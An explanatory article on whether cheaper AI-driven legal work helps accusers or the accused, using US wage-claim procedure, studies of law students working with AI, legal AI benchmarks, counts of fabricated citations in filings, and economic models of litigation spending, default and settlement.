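# Does cheap AI legal labour favour accusers or the accused?

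## Who pays for what when one party accuses another?

Legal labour is the work of finding a claim, drafting the papers that a court requires, reading evidence and preparing arguments. Lawyers and their staff have done most of it, at a price that keeps many disputes out of court. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that read and write text now do part of this work for much less money, and people with and without lawyers use them. The saving could help the accuser, who starts the case (a plaintiff or claimant in civil law, a prosecutor in criminal law), or the accused, who must answer it. Which of them gains more depends partly on who pays the costs of a case, and when.

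Most research on the question concerns the United States. Federal courts share one set of procedural rules, while state and local courts may use different steps and names, as the National Women's Law Center notes in *Civil Litigation Process*.

### A wage claim, from grievance to judgment

Yonathan Arbel's *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI* (2025) describes a woman in Queens, New York, whom a family hired as a housekeeper for $600 a week and then paid $300. Arbel notes that the word for what happened to her, "stiffed", describes bad treatment but not yet a legal wrong. Sociologists of law identify three steps from one to the other: naming (seeing that one has suffered an injury), blaming (holding somebody responsible for it) and claiming (asserting a right against them). People take these steps on their own, usually without advice, and sociologists believe that most potential cases end during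 them. Poor households are twice as likely as middle-income ones to do nothing about a legal problem. Arbel cites an estimate that Americans leave about 120 million legal problems unresolved every year, though he calls estimates in this field notoriously unreliable.

Suppose a housekeeper in a similar position does go further, and $3,000 of what the family failed to pay her is minimum wages and overtime. Under the U.S. Code's *Title 29—Labor*, the family owes her that $3,000, another $3,000, and a reasonable fee for her lawyer. The federal right covers only minimum wages and overtime, so state law governs any other part of a broken promise about pay. She has two years from each missed payment to sue over it, or three if the family broke the law wilfully.

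She starts by filing a complaint, the document that sets out the facts, the harm and the remedy she wants. Arbel cites an average lawyer's rate of $292 an hour, so ten hours of work would cost nearly all of the $3,000. She can instead write the complaint and conduct the case without a lawyer, as a self-represented (or "pro se") litigant. Either way, the court charges her a filing fee. In federal district court the fee is $411, made up of $350 under the U.S. Code's *District court; filing and miscellaneous fees; rules of court* and a $61 administrative charge, which the Judicial Conference raised from $55 on 1 December 2026 in its *Miscellaneous Fee Schedules*. A judge can waive the fee for someone who cannot pay it, and a state small claims court will usually cost her less. The Secretary of Labor may also sue on her behalf, in which case the public pays for the work and she loses her own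 right to sue over the same wages.

The accuser must next arrange and pay for service, the formal delivery of notice of the case to the family. In many places a deputy sheriff or a professional process server delivers the papers, according to the American Bar Association's *Steps in a Trial*, and some courts allow delivery by mail. In federal court she can ask the family to waive formal delivery. If the family refuses without good cause, it has to reimburse her for the expense, under Rule 4 of the *Federal Rules of Civil Procedure* (2024), in Lewis & Clark Law School's edition. If it agrees, it has 60 days to respond instead of the usual 21, under Rule 12 as given in Crushendo's *FRCP 12 Defenses and objections*. If she has not served the papers after 90 days, the court may dismiss her case.

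The accused family or its lawyer must then write an answer, which admits or denies her allegations and raises any defence, for example that she waited too long to sue. Federal courts charge nothing for filing an answer, but some state courts, including California's, charge a fee.

An accused who doesn't respond to a claim loses by default judgment. Under Rule 55, in the University of Iowa's *Title VII. Judgment (Rules 54-63)*, the court clerk must record the default of a party who fails to respond. If the claim is for a fixed or calculable sum and the accused has never appeared, the clerk must then enter judgment for that sum when the accuser requests it and swears to the amount, without a judge weighing the evidence. Debt cases often end this way. The accused can ask a judge to set the judgment aside, but needs a recognised reason, such as excusable neglect, which must be raised within a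 year. The federal government has more protection than a household, because the claimant must prove the case with evidence even if the government fails to respond.

A party's entry cost is what it must spend before the contest begins. For the housekeeper, this covers working out that she has a claim, preparing the complaint, paying the filing fee and having the complaint served on the family. For the family, it covers preparing an answer, on a timetable that the housekeeper started.

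Before answering, the family can file a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end the case because a legal rule defeats it even if the housekeeper's facts are true. The family pays for the motion, and the housekeeper pays for the reply. If she doesn't reply, she may lose before anyone has looked at evidence such as her payslips.

A case that survives moves into discovery, where each side must hand over relevant documents and evidence. The Justice Department's *Civil Procedures* lists the main tools: requests for documents, written questions, and depositions, in which one side questions a witness in person before the trial. Each side pays to draft its own requests and ordinarily pays to search its own files when it receives one. In a wage dispute, the employer tends to hold more of the records, so it has more to search and more to hide. A party that ignores a request risks a court order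 and then penalties. After discovery or earlier, either side may ask for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial on the ground that no important fact is in real dispute. If one side doesn't properly contest a fact at this point, the judge may treat it as settled.

The parties can settle at any time, even before the accuser files a complaint, and very few cases reach trial. Each side compares the offer with its likely result in court and the legal bills it would still have to pay to get there. If they don't agree, both sides keep paying those bills.

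At trial the housekeeper must show that her account is more likely than not to be true. *Civil Cases*, the U.S. federal courts' guide for the public, calls this standard "preponderance of the evidence". If she proves the full amount, the family owes her $6,000, her lawyer's reasonable fee and her court costs. She normally has to wait 30 days before she can enforce the judgment. If the family still does not pay, she must find its bank account or other property and start a further procedure to collect from it.

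Arbel puts the cost of common disputes at $2,754 to $6,370. Commercial parties that litigate a case to the end spend about $2 million on outside lawyers, according to a 2010 survey of large companies that he cites.

### When the state is the accuser

The same unpaid wages can lead to a criminal case. An employer who wilfully breaks the federal wage law faces a fine of up to $10,000 and, after an earlier conviction of the same kind, up to six months in prison. The housekeeper can report the family but cannot prosecute them herself. A public prosecutor decides whether to charge, and can decline even if her evidence is good. Taxpayers pay for the prosecutor and for the investigators who gather the evidence.

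The prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, a much higher standard than "more likely than not". The accused does not have to prove anything and may stay silent. A judge can order the arrest of an accused person who fails to appear, but cannot convict them merely for not answering the charge, so criminal law has no equivalent of the default judgment. The criminal equivalent of settlement is the guilty plea, which accounts for most American convictions.

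Under *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), prosecutors also have a constitutional duty to disclose important evidence that favours the accused. In the same year, the Supreme Court held in *Gideon v. Wainwright* that states must provide a lawyer for people who face serious charges and cannot afford one. The state therefore often pays for both sides and decides how much each gets. American civil law has no general right to a lawyer paid for by the state. A housekeeper with a claim and a debtor with a defence must both pay a lawyer, find free help or manage alone. Legal aid organisations turn away about 1.8 million people a year, according to Arbel.

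### Who pays the lawyers

Under the American rule, each side pays its own lawyers, whoever wins. Rule 54 of the federal rules normally allows the winner to recover "costs" such as court fees and transcripts, but not lawyers' fees. Defending a small claim can therefore cost more than paying it. An accused who spends $4,000 on lawyers to defeat a $3,000 claim is $1,000 worse off than if he had paid the claim on the first day.

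Legislatures make exceptions through fee shifting, which requires the loser to pay some or all of the winner's legal costs. Under the wage statute, an employer who loses pays the worker's lawyer, but an employer who wins ordinarily still pays its own lawyer.

Under the English rule of fee shifting, the loser generally pays most of the winner's reasonable legal costs on top of their own. This makes strong claims and defences cheaper but doubtful ones riskier, and a person with few savings may fear the other side's bill more than their own. In English small claims, however, and in the employment tribunals where a wage claim would normally go, each side usually pays its own lawyers' fees.

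Contingency fees can let an accuser with a good claim but no money hire a lawyer. The lawyer charges nothing unless the client wins, then takes a share of the money, often about a third in the United States. A third of the housekeeper's $6,000 is $2,000, which buys less than seven hours at the average rate, so few lawyers would take her case without the statutory fee. A third of a $150,000 injury claim buys about 170 hours. Contingency fees therefore help poor people mainly when their claims are large. They rarely help the accused, since a successful defence ordinarily produces no money to share.

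### Repeat players and one-shot litigants

The contrast between accuser and accused is separate from the one in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974), by the legal scholar Marc Galanter, which divides parties by how often they go to court. People can easily mix the two when they picture the accuser as the weaker party, such as a worker against a company, or as the stronger one, such as a bank against a borrower.

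A repeat player is a party that litigates often, such as an insurer, a debt buyer (a firm that buys unpaid debts and collects them) or a prosecutor's office. Galanter's definition adds that it expects more cases of the same kind, has little at stake in any one of them, and has the resources to pursue its long-run interests. A one-shot litigant goes to court once or rarely. Its claim is either very large relative to its size, as with a serious injury, or too small to be worth the cost of enforcing, as when a shopkeeper gives a customer less than they paid for. Galanter argued that repetition itself brings advantages, including expertise and low start-up costs.

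He treated the two types as ends of a scale and did not equate them with rich and poor. A wealthy person on trial for the first time is a one-shot litigant, and a homeless man whom the police arrest every month is in court often but has none of a typical repeat litigant's resources.

Crossing the two contrasts gives four kinds of case:

| | One-shot accused | Repeat-player accused |
|---|---|---|
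| **One-shot accuser** | Tenant against small landlord | Injured driver against insurer |
| **Repeat-player accuser** | Debt buyer against debtor | Company against company |

Galanter counted landlords as repeat players, which fits a firm with a thousand flats but not a person who lets out one. The injured driver often sues the other driver by name, but that driver's insurer runs the defence and pays. A dispute between two companies belongs in the bottom-right cell only if both litigate regularly. The housekeeper's suit against a family belongs in the same cell as the tenant's, but it would move one cell to the right if she worked for a national cleaning chain. Nearly all criminal cases belong in the same cell as the debt buyer's.

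The cells differ greatly in size. Galanter's *Afterword* (1975) draws on a study of civil courts in Baltimore, Cleveland and Milwaukee. After most divorce-related cases were excluded, organisations suing individuals made up 45 per cent of the cases, and individuals suing organisations 16 per cent. The figures are half a century old, and they rest on the rough assumption that every organisation is a repeat player and every individual a one-shot litigant.

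If software makes complaints cheaper to write, the debt buyer and the injured driver both benefit, though the debt buyer is usually the stronger party in its case and the driver is usually the weaker. If the software mainly helps parties with many similar cases, the benefit goes to the debt buyer, which brings claims, and the insurer, which defends against them.

### What "favour" could mean

Cheap legal labour might favour accusers in the sense that more of them would bring cases, including housekeepers who used to give up. But the number of cases doesn't determine how they end. If accusers once brought 100 cases and won 60, and now bring 200 and win 90, their success rate has dropped from 60 to 45 per cent, even though 30 more of them have won.

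Favouring accusers can also mean that they win more of the cases they bring. But a debt buyer can win by default when a debtor doesn't answer, so its win rate can fall because more debtors answer, even if the quality of its claims hasn't changed.

Better settlements are harder to observe because the terms are often private and a believable threat to sue can raise an offer without any filing. Court records may therefore not show the accuser's gain at all. For the accused, a better settlement means paying less to end the same dispute.

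Finally, a party may benefit only because its costs fall. A family that spends $500 on its defence instead of $3,000 is better off even if it loses as often as before. If the housekeeper's bill also falls by $2,500 and the result is unchanged, both sides are better off, but neither has gained an advantage over the other.

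## How much cheaper has AI made legal work, and which work?

How much a party saves depends on how much of its work is reading and writing, because AI has done little to make the rest cheaper. Some researchers have measured the saving by timing people who do legal tasks with and without AI, while others have given a whole task to an AI system and graded the result.

### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomised trial, conducted in 2023. Law students completed realistic tasks, including drafting a complaint, and some of them could use OpenAI's GPT-4. The graders did not know who had used it. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their work improved only slightly, and not on every task.

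Later tools improved quality as well. *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two of them with 127 law students. One was OpenAI's o1-preview, a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers. The other was Vincent AI, a product for lawyers that retrieves legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks without AI and two with each tool. Productivity, which reflects both quality and speed, rose by 50 to 130 per cent on five of the six tasks.

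In an earlier version of the paper, the researchers reported time and quality separately. According to LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025), students took 12 to 28 per cent less time with o1-preview on five tasks, and 14 to 37 per cent less with Vincent AI. Their marks rose on four tasks, mostly because the writing was clearer and better organised. The evidence on accuracy was mixed. The productivity gains were especially large for writing a persuasive letter, which an accuser often does before suing, and for analysing a complaint, which the accused must do first.

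Nicholas Bednar and three colleagues at the University of Minnesota published another trial in 2026, with about 100 students and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, the students had up to 75 minutes to turn five sources on an unfamiliar subject into a memo explaining one legal rule. Those with AI wrote better memos and finished sooner. They also did better afterwards, when everyone had to apply the rule to new facts without AI. Finally, all the students used AI to revise that second answer in 20 minutes. Weak drafts tended to improve, while strong ones often got slightly worse.

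Starting a case also involves checking facts against a list of legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026), 66 law students checked debt-collection papers against seven requirements, such as proof that the debtor's last payment was recent enough for the creditor to sue. An AI assistant recommended an answer on each requirement and highlighted the passage it relied on. Students who used it were 25.9 per cent faster and 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement. The highlighting may matter a good deal. In an earlier trial with 206 students, also described in the paper, AI highlights cut the time needed to work through a complaint by 30 per cent, but AI summaries alone saved no time.

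Across these trials, AI usually saved the students between an eighth and a third of their time. Cutting a $3,000 legal bill by that much would help, but the client would still owe at least $2,000. The students still had to read the material and rewrite the drafts. Most of them used models that developers have since replaced, and none had a client to question or a judge to satisfy.

### Work that AI does alone

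The cost falls much further when AI does nearly all of the work, so it matters how good that work is. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) collects scores from several standard tests for AI systems. On LegalBench, a test of legal reasoning, the best reported accuracy rose from about 64 per cent in early 2023 to 89 per cent in October 2026.

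AI is also good at explaining the law. In a May 2026 study, 16 contracts professors wrote short answers to the kinds of questions students ask, then compared anonymous pairs of answers. They preferred the AI's answer to a colleague's about three-quarters of the time, as Boston reports in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*. A worker who hasn't been paid what she is owed needs this kind of explanation before she can see that she has a claim.

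Whole pieces of legal work are harder for AI. The Legal Agent Benchmark, from the legal AI company Harvey, gives a model a set of files and requires a finished product. The model passes a task only if it meets every criterion. On 19 November 2026 Google's Gemini 4 Argon led the ranking in Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026). It passed 27 per cent of the tasks, although it met 96 per cent of the criteria. Under this rule, a model with a 96.3 per cent chance of meeting each of 35 separate criteria would pass only 27 per cent of the time.

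The best score on the Vals AI test rose from about 7 per cent in May to 25 per cent in October, according to Zhang and colleagues, though Vals AI has also revised the test. The ranking includes no human lawyers, so it doesn't show how many would pass. Zhang and colleagues also cite a test on which no model completed a single legal matter in full, but their employer, micro1, produces that test.

A draft that meets 96 per cent of the criteria can save a lawyer a lot of time because she can find and correct the faults, but a self-represented person may not know which part is wrong.

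### What has not become cheaper

In *AI Speeds Up Litigation Tasks But Not Overall Pace Of Cases* (Karp, 2026), American litigators said AI saves them time on first drafts, legal research and building a timeline from a large set of documents. One said that AI can find the conflicts in a thousand documents early in a case, which would take a paralegal or young lawyer several weeks.

The same lawyers saw little change in the courtroom. A person still has to question witnesses, argue before the judge and decide which arguments to make. Adam Shartzer, a patent litigator, told Karp that cases still "move on the schedule the court sets". If AI brings more cases to the same number of judges, waits for a hearing or ruling could get longer.

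Testimony costs about as much as it did before AI. AI can prepare questions for a housekeeper's deposition about the hours she worked, but she still has to attend and answer them. An expert witness still charges for giving an opinion and defending it under questioning. A process server still has to deliver the papers, and the court still charges a filing fee. Whoever files a document is still responsible for its mistakes, even if AI wrote the first draft.

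### The price of a simple complaint

In a 2024 comparison that Arbel cites, a contract review cost an average of $74.26 when a lawyer did it and 25 cents when GPT-4 did. The 25 cents covers only the cost of running the model, not the time of anyone who checks the result.

The table below gives rough costs for the housekeeper's complaint, assuming ten hours of work at Arbel's average rate of $292 an hour. On the Vals AI ranking, Gemini 4 Argon cost an average of $10.55 per task, and each task took about half an hour. Muse Ember, which came second with a pass rate of 25 per cent, cost 12 cents. A complaint about unpaid wages is probably simpler than most of the tasks in that test, so $11 is a cautious estimate. The middle column assumes that AI saves a lawyer 37 per cent of her time, the largest cut in the 2025 figures, and that she passes the full saving on to the client.

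| | Lawyer without AI | Lawyer with AI | Self-represented with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer's time | $2,920 | $1,840 | $0 |
| Running the AI | $0 | $11 | $11 |
| Federal filing fee | $411 | $411 | $411 |
| **Total** | **about $3,330** | **about $2,260** | **about $420** |

The big saving comes from not hiring a lawyer. The filing fee then makes up nearly all of what the housekeeper pays, unless a judge waives it. The last column leaves out her own time and the greater risk that she loses a good claim through a mistake. She saves about $2,900 if she would otherwise have hired a lawyer, but if she would have given up, she spends $420 and gains a chance of winning.

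Lawyers may also keep the savings from AI instead of passing them on to clients. According to industry figures cited by Zhang and colleagues, American law firms raised their rates by 7.3 per cent in 2025, and the largest firms raised theirs by about 9 per cent. The largest firms rarely act for people such as housekeepers, but their rates show that legal fees don't necessarily fall when the work becomes cheaper to produce.

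### Fabricated citations and the cost of checking

Lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier court decisions. A language model writes by predicting likely text, and it can produce a convincing name, court and page number for a decision that does not exist. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers whose brief relied on cases that ChatGPT had made up.

Since April 2025, Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has kept a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* gave an early count of 712 decisions. By 23 November 2026 he had found 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026).

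But new cases are becoming rarer. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. By late November he had found 117 for the fourth, a pace of about 200 for the quarter. He attributes the decline mainly to better models. Some of the latest drop may disappear as he finds more decisions, and judges may also be less likely to write about the problem now that it is familiar.

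Charlotin thinks the total is small. The 2,334 decisions worldwide are few compared with the 15 million civil cases that, according to Worledge and colleagues, are filed in American state courts each year. But the database includes a fake citation only if somebody noticed it and a court mentioned it, so the true number must be higher.

Most of the cases with fake citations involve self-represented people, though more than 800 involve lawyers, as Hicks notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). For the United States, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) lists 1,058 cases in early June, about 60 per cent involving self-represented people and 40 per cent involving lawyers. In Canada, Law360 Canada reports that self-represented people submitted the fictitious cases in 87 of 111 decisions, or 78 per cent. These figures don't give an error rate for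 either group, because nobody has counted the AI-assisted filings without fake citations.

Fake cases are also the easiest AI mistakes to catch. Anyone can look up a citation on CourtListener, a free database of court records, to see whether the decision exists. Checking whether it supports the argument requires reading it, and checking whether a later court overturned it usually requires a paid subscription. Hicks also describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily or dropped good arguments from earlier filings, mistakes that only someone who understands the case is likely to notice.

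Checking therefore limits the saving most in work that relies most on legal sources. Suppose a brief cites 15 decisions and a lawyer needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each. The reading takes two and a half hours and costs $730 at the average rate, however quickly AI wrote the brief. A careful lawyer would have read those decisions anyway, so AI saves her the searching and typing but not the reading. A self-represented person can skip the reading, but then the judge and the other side may have to do it. If the other side has a lawyer, it pays by the hour for that checking, including the time spent finding out that a case is fake.

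A complaint needs less of this checking than a brief, because the housekeeper knows better than any lawyer when she worked and what the family paid her.

### Which side does more of the cheaper work?

Before a case begins, the accuser does almost all the legal work, from recognising the claim to writing the complaint, and AI has made that work much cheaper. The accused can use AI to understand the complaint and draft an answer, but he usually has less to write because he can admit or deny each allegation in a few words. One good defence may be enough for him, whereas the accuser has to establish every part of her claim.

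If the accused never responds, the accuser does all of the work, and nearly all of it is paperwork. The two sides' savings are more equal when the accused responds, because both then write motions and replies, analyse documents, and still pay people to attend depositions and hearings. The accused may save more than the accuser during discovery if he holds most of the records. Few cases reach trial and many end soon after filing, so in a typical civil case the accuser probably does more of the work that AI has made cheaper.

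The size of the saving also depends on what the accuser paid before. Arbel thinks Nora and David Freeman Engstrom overstate their argument that large firms had already automated much of their litigation while individuals had not, but he sees some truth in it for the years before AI spread. A debt buyer that fills in the same template for thousands of debtors spends little on drafting each complaint, so AI can save it little per case. The housekeeper has no template, so AI can save her most of the cost of a complaint.

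## What does economics predict when legal work gets cheaper?

Cheaper legal work does not necessarily help accusers, because the accused may be able to buy it at the same price. Economists therefore study a lawsuit as a contest in which each side decides how much to spend, expecting the other to do the same.

### A lawsuit as a contest

Suppose an accuser and an accused dispute a sum of money, J. Each buys legal effort, such as hours of competent work. The accuser buys eA units at cA each, and the accused buys eD units at cD each. The accuser wins with probability eA/(eA + eD), her share of the total effort. If she puts in 30 hours and he puts in 10, she wins three times out of four. This is the simplest case of a model from Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure*. It assumes that the merits are even, each side pays its own lawyers and nobody settles.

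Each side keeps buying effort until one more dollar of it improves the expected result by only a dollar. The accuser reaches that point when J·eD/(eA + eD)² = cA, and the accused when J·eA/(eA + eD)² = cD. Multiplying the first equation by eA and the second by eD makes their left-hand sides identical, so cA·eA = cD·eD. In other words, both sides spend the same amount of money, even if one of them pays more per hour. Two results follow:

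- Each side spends J·cA·cD/(cA + cD)².
- The accuser wins with probability cD/(cA + cD).

The table applies these formulas to a $20,000 dispute. The accuser's gain and the accused's loss are averages that include each side's spending on the contest.

| Price of an hour (accuser / accused) | Each side spends | Hours bought (accuser / accused) | Accuser wins | Accuser gains | Accused loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
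| $250 / $250 | $5,000 | 20 / 20 | 1/2 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $125 / $125 | $5,000 | 40 / 40 | 1/2 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| $125 / $250 | $4,444 | 36 / 18 | 2/3 | $8,889 | $17,778 |
| $250 / $125 | $4,444 | 18 / 36 | 1/3 | $2,222 | $11,111 |

If the price of legal work halves for both sides, they spend the same money, produce twice as much paperwork and get the same result. If it halves only for the accuser, her chance of winning rises from a half to two-thirds, and the accused buys slightly less effort because he is less likely to win.

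Once a contest has begun, AI helps the side whose costs fall by the larger proportion, which may well be the weaker side. Suppose a company with templates and trained staff pays $100 for work that would cost a household $300, and that the company, as the accuser, wins three-quarters of the time. If AI lets both of them buy the work for $50, the company wins only half the time, even though its own costs have halved.

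In Katz's more general model, an equal fall in the cost of legal work can still favour one side. The advantage goes to the side whose extra work loses its value more slowly. A debtor who has already paid may need only a receipt and a page of explanation, and further pages add little. A company defending a complicated pricing policy can probably keep finding useful arguments for much longer.

### The cost of getting in

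Before the contest starts, the accuser pays an entry cost F to sue and the accused pays an entry cost G to answer. If their unit costs are equal, the accuser expects to win J/2 and spend J/4, so a contested suit is worth J/4 − F to her. She sues only if F is less than J/4. The accused loses J if he defaults. If he answers, he expects to lose J/2 and spend J/4 plus G, so answering is worthwhile only if G is less than J/4.

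If F falls from $5,000 to $500, the smallest contested suit worth bringing falls from $20,000 to $2,000. For example, contesting the housekeeper's $6,000 claim is worth $1,500 to her, so she would not pay a lawyer $3,330 to prepare and file the complaint, but she would pay $420 to do it herself with AI. (This ignores the rule that the family must pay her lawyer if she wins.) Even if drafting were free, the $411 filing fee would make a contested federal suit for less than about $1,640 not worth bringing, unless a judge waived the fee.

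A fall in G has the opposite effect. Suppose J is $3,000 and answering costs $1,500. Since that is more than J/4, or $750, the accused defaults, and an accuser who spent $300 on filing makes $2,700. If AI cuts the cost of answering to $100, he answers, and she makes only $450. If filing cost her $1,000 instead of $300, she would lose $250 by suing, so she wouldn't sue.

| Dispute over $3,000 | Answering costs $1,500 | Answering costs $100 |
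|---|---|---|
| **Suing costs $1,000** | Default: accuser gains $2,000, accused loses $3,000 | No suit |
| **Suing costs $300** | Default: accuser gains $2,700, accused loses $3,000 | Contest: accuser gains $450, accused loses $2,350 |

In the left-hand column, cheaper filing earns the accuser another $700 and makes no difference to the accused. Cheaper answering changes the outcome in both rows. For small claims that the accused used to ignore, cheaper answering therefore matters much more than cheaper filing.

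Cheaper defence can also eliminate a whole range of suits. If suing costs the accuser $300 (F) and defending costs the accused $1,500 (G), she can profit by default from any claim between $300 and $6,000. If G falls to $100, he defaults only on claims below $400. He contests larger ones, and a contested claim must exceed $1,200 to cover her $300 cost. Claims between $400 and $1,200 are then no longer worth bringing.

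This reasoning assumes that the accuser can foresee who will answer. A debt buyer usually can't, but it may know from experience what share of debtors answer. If suing costs it $1,000, it makes $2,000 from each debtor who defaults on a $3,000 claim and loses $250 on each one who answers. It would stop suing only if about eight in nine debtors answered, so a modest rise in answers would reduce its profits, but it would keep suing.

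### Suits brought for the settlement

An accuser can also profit from a case she would never take to trial. *A Model in Which Suits Are Brought for Their Nuisance Value* (Rosenberg and Shavell, 1985) describes a claim for $1,000 that has a 1 per cent chance of success. Filing it costs $25 and taking it through trial costs another $100, so the accuser would drop it if the accused fought back. But fighting back would cost him $200, and if he ignored the claim he would lose the $1,000 by default. If she offers to settle for $180, paying is his cheapest choice.

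A suit of this kind is profitable whenever it costs less to file than to defend against, provided the claim is larger than the filing cost. The accused will not pay more to settle than his defence would cost. The same mechanism can help an accuser whose claim is good but too small to justify a trial. In another of Rosenberg and Shavell's examples, the accuser has a 70 per cent chance of winning $300, but a trial would cost her $250. She can still settle for up to $200, because the accused would have to spend that much to defend himself.

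Cheaper legal work lowers both the cost of filing a suit and the cost of defending one. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, applies the model to AI and concludes that frivolous filings will increase if filing costs fall faster than defence costs, and decrease if defence costs fall faster. The number of suits and the profit from each can also move in different directions. If the cost of filing falls from $25 to $5 and the cost of defence from $200 to $40, a nuisance suit is still profitable, but the most an accuser can make from it falls from $175 to $35. She would need five suits to make what she used to make from one, and although AI makes it easier to write five, she would also need five people to sue.

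AI doesn't reduce court fees, so they still limit the profit from filing hopeless claims just for the settlement. If an accused could defeat such a claim in federal court for $300, they wouldn't settle for more than that, so nobody would pay $411 to file it. In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz (2025) also expects cheaper litigation to make defendants with strong cases less willing to pay nuisance settlements.

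Large companies have long been able to defend themselves cheaply against some of these suits. Rosenberg and Shavell imagine a company that faces 1,000 related claims. It spends $20,000 once on investigating the facts the claims share and $50 on each claim, or $70 per claim. An accuser whose filing costs exceed $70 has no reason to sue. A person who faced only one of those claims would have to pay for the $20,000 investigation alone, so he has more to gain than the company if AI makes the investigation cheap.

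In the model, these suits do not occur under the English rule. An accuser who drops her case has to pay the accused's legal costs, so the accused can safely refuse to settle.

Bebchuk (1987), in *Suing Solely to Extract a Settlement Offer*, thought this explanation covered only some nuisance suits, since the accused can often respond cheaply at first. He proposed that nuisance suits also work because the accused can't tell whether the accuser is bluffing. The accuser knows more about her injury, and perhaps about what a trial would cost her, so the accused may offer to settle in case she would go to trial.

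In a simplified version, there are two types of accuser. A serious accuser expects a judgment of $10,000 and trial costs of $4,000, so she will settle for $6,000. A bluffer will drop the case if she gets no offer. A trial would cost the accused $4,000 in legal fees, so refusing to settle with a serious accuser costs him $14,000. Offering everyone $6,000 is cheaper for him than offering nothing if more than about 43 per cent of accusers are serious. If AI cuts his own trial costs to $1,000, that threshold rises to about 55 per cent.

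Cheap defence therefore makes bluffing less profitable, but it also makes the accused less likely to offer anything to a serious accuser. Cheap filing also hurts serious accusers if it attracts more bluffers. In Bebchuk's full model, more bluffers lead to lower offers for everyone, and more people with serious claims have to go to trial. AI may also make bluffers harder to recognise, because a well-written letter no longer shows that the sender has paid a lawyer.

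### What if one side cannot afford to fight?

So far both sides could pay for as much effort as they wanted. Suppose instead that the accused in a $20,000 case has only $800 and that answering costs $1,500. Answering would be worth the money, since a contest on equal terms would reduce his expected loss by $5,000. But he can't afford it, so he loses all $20,000 by default.

If AI cuts the cost of answering to $100, the accused can answer and spend the other $700 on his defence. The accuser does best by spending about $3,040, and the accused then wins about 19 per cent of the time. His expected loss, including what he spends, falls to about $17,060. The accuser's expected gain, before her filing costs, falls by about $6,800 because she used to win the whole sum uncontested.

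After that, cheaper effort doesn't help him in this model. His $700 buys more, but so does her $3,040, and she still outspends him by more than four to one.

The result is very different if a case needs only a limited amount of work, because cheap labour then makes the contest fairer and less expensive. Suppose that after 20 hours neither side has anything useful to add. At $250 an hour, an accused with $1,000 for his defence buys four hours, the accuser buys about 14, and she wins 78 per cent of the time. At $25 an hour, each side can buy all 20 hours for $500, and she wins half the time.

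### Will AI start a legal arms race?

In *AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper*, Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) expect that in many disputes lawyers will do more work, which will use up the savings. Curl was then a law student at Harvard, and Kapoor and Narayanan are computer scientists at Princeton. They distinguish what lawyers produce, such as motions and briefs, from the outcomes clients want, such as a good settlement. A brief helps a client mainly by being better than the opponent's. If AI improves both, they write, "the competitive equilibrium simply shifts upward", and each side needs more work to get the same result.

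They give two further reasons to expect this. Lawyers who charge by the hour earn more when a case requires more work. And one side can gain by making the case expensive for the other, because the party with the higher costs tends to settle on worse terms. They point to the digitisation of documents, which could have made discovery cheaper but seems to have left it expensive, though they admit the evidence is limited. If they are right, AI should increase docket entries (recorded events such as motions and responses) from both sides without much change in who wins.

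This is the second row of the first table, where both sides' costs halve and their paperwork doubles. The arms-race argument is convincing for two companies that can both pay for as much legal work as they find useful. It is weaker when one side starts with no legal help, because it assumes that both sides already had some. A debtor who used to ignore a claim and now files a basic defence has gained something, even if the creditor then writes a longer reply.

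The size of the dispute also matters. In the contest model, each side spends $750 on a $3,000 case. At Arbel's average rate of $292 an hour, that buys about two and a half hours, barely enough to read the papers and write a short response. At a tenth of the price, $750 would buy more than 25 hours, probably more than a simple wage or debt case needs. In a $20 million case, each side could already afford thousands of hours and may always have more documents to read or experts to challenge.

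Curl and colleagues accept some of these limits, noting that some legal doctrines are only so complicated and that courts often limit how long filings can be. They agree that debtors need more legal help, although rules on who may practise law could prevent AI companies from providing it. They also expect cheaper filing to bring more disputes to court, and cite a rough estimate by Arbel that litigation will grow two- to fivefold. So an arms race within each case would not stop new accusers from suing.

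### Would more cases go to trial?

Most cases settle, so cheap legal work could have its largest effect on the terms of settlement. Suppose the accuser in a $20,000 dispute thinks she has a 60 per cent chance of winning, while the accused thinks she has a 40 per cent chance. If a trial would cost each of them $5,000, she will accept anything above $7,000 and he will pay anything up to $13,000, so they can settle for an amount in between. If a trial would cost each of them $1,500, she wants at least $10,500 and he will pay at most $9,500, so they go to trial.

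Thompson uses this reasoning to predict that AI will cause more trials under both the American and English rules. Cheap litigation also protects each side from a bad settlement. The accuser no longer has to consider accepting $7,000 for a claim she values at $12,000, and the accused no longer has to consider paying $13,000 for one he values at $8,000. But AI might also reduce trials by predicting results well enough to bring the two sides' estimates together.

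Abramowicz simulated the effect of halving legal costs. In his starting case, the parties litigated 6.2 per cent of disputes, and halving the costs made litigation 2.3 times as common. Under other assumptions about how strong the claims were and how well the parties could judge them, the effect ranged from no change to 3.4 times as much litigation. He did not choose among these assumptions, because nobody can observe all the disputes that never reach a court.

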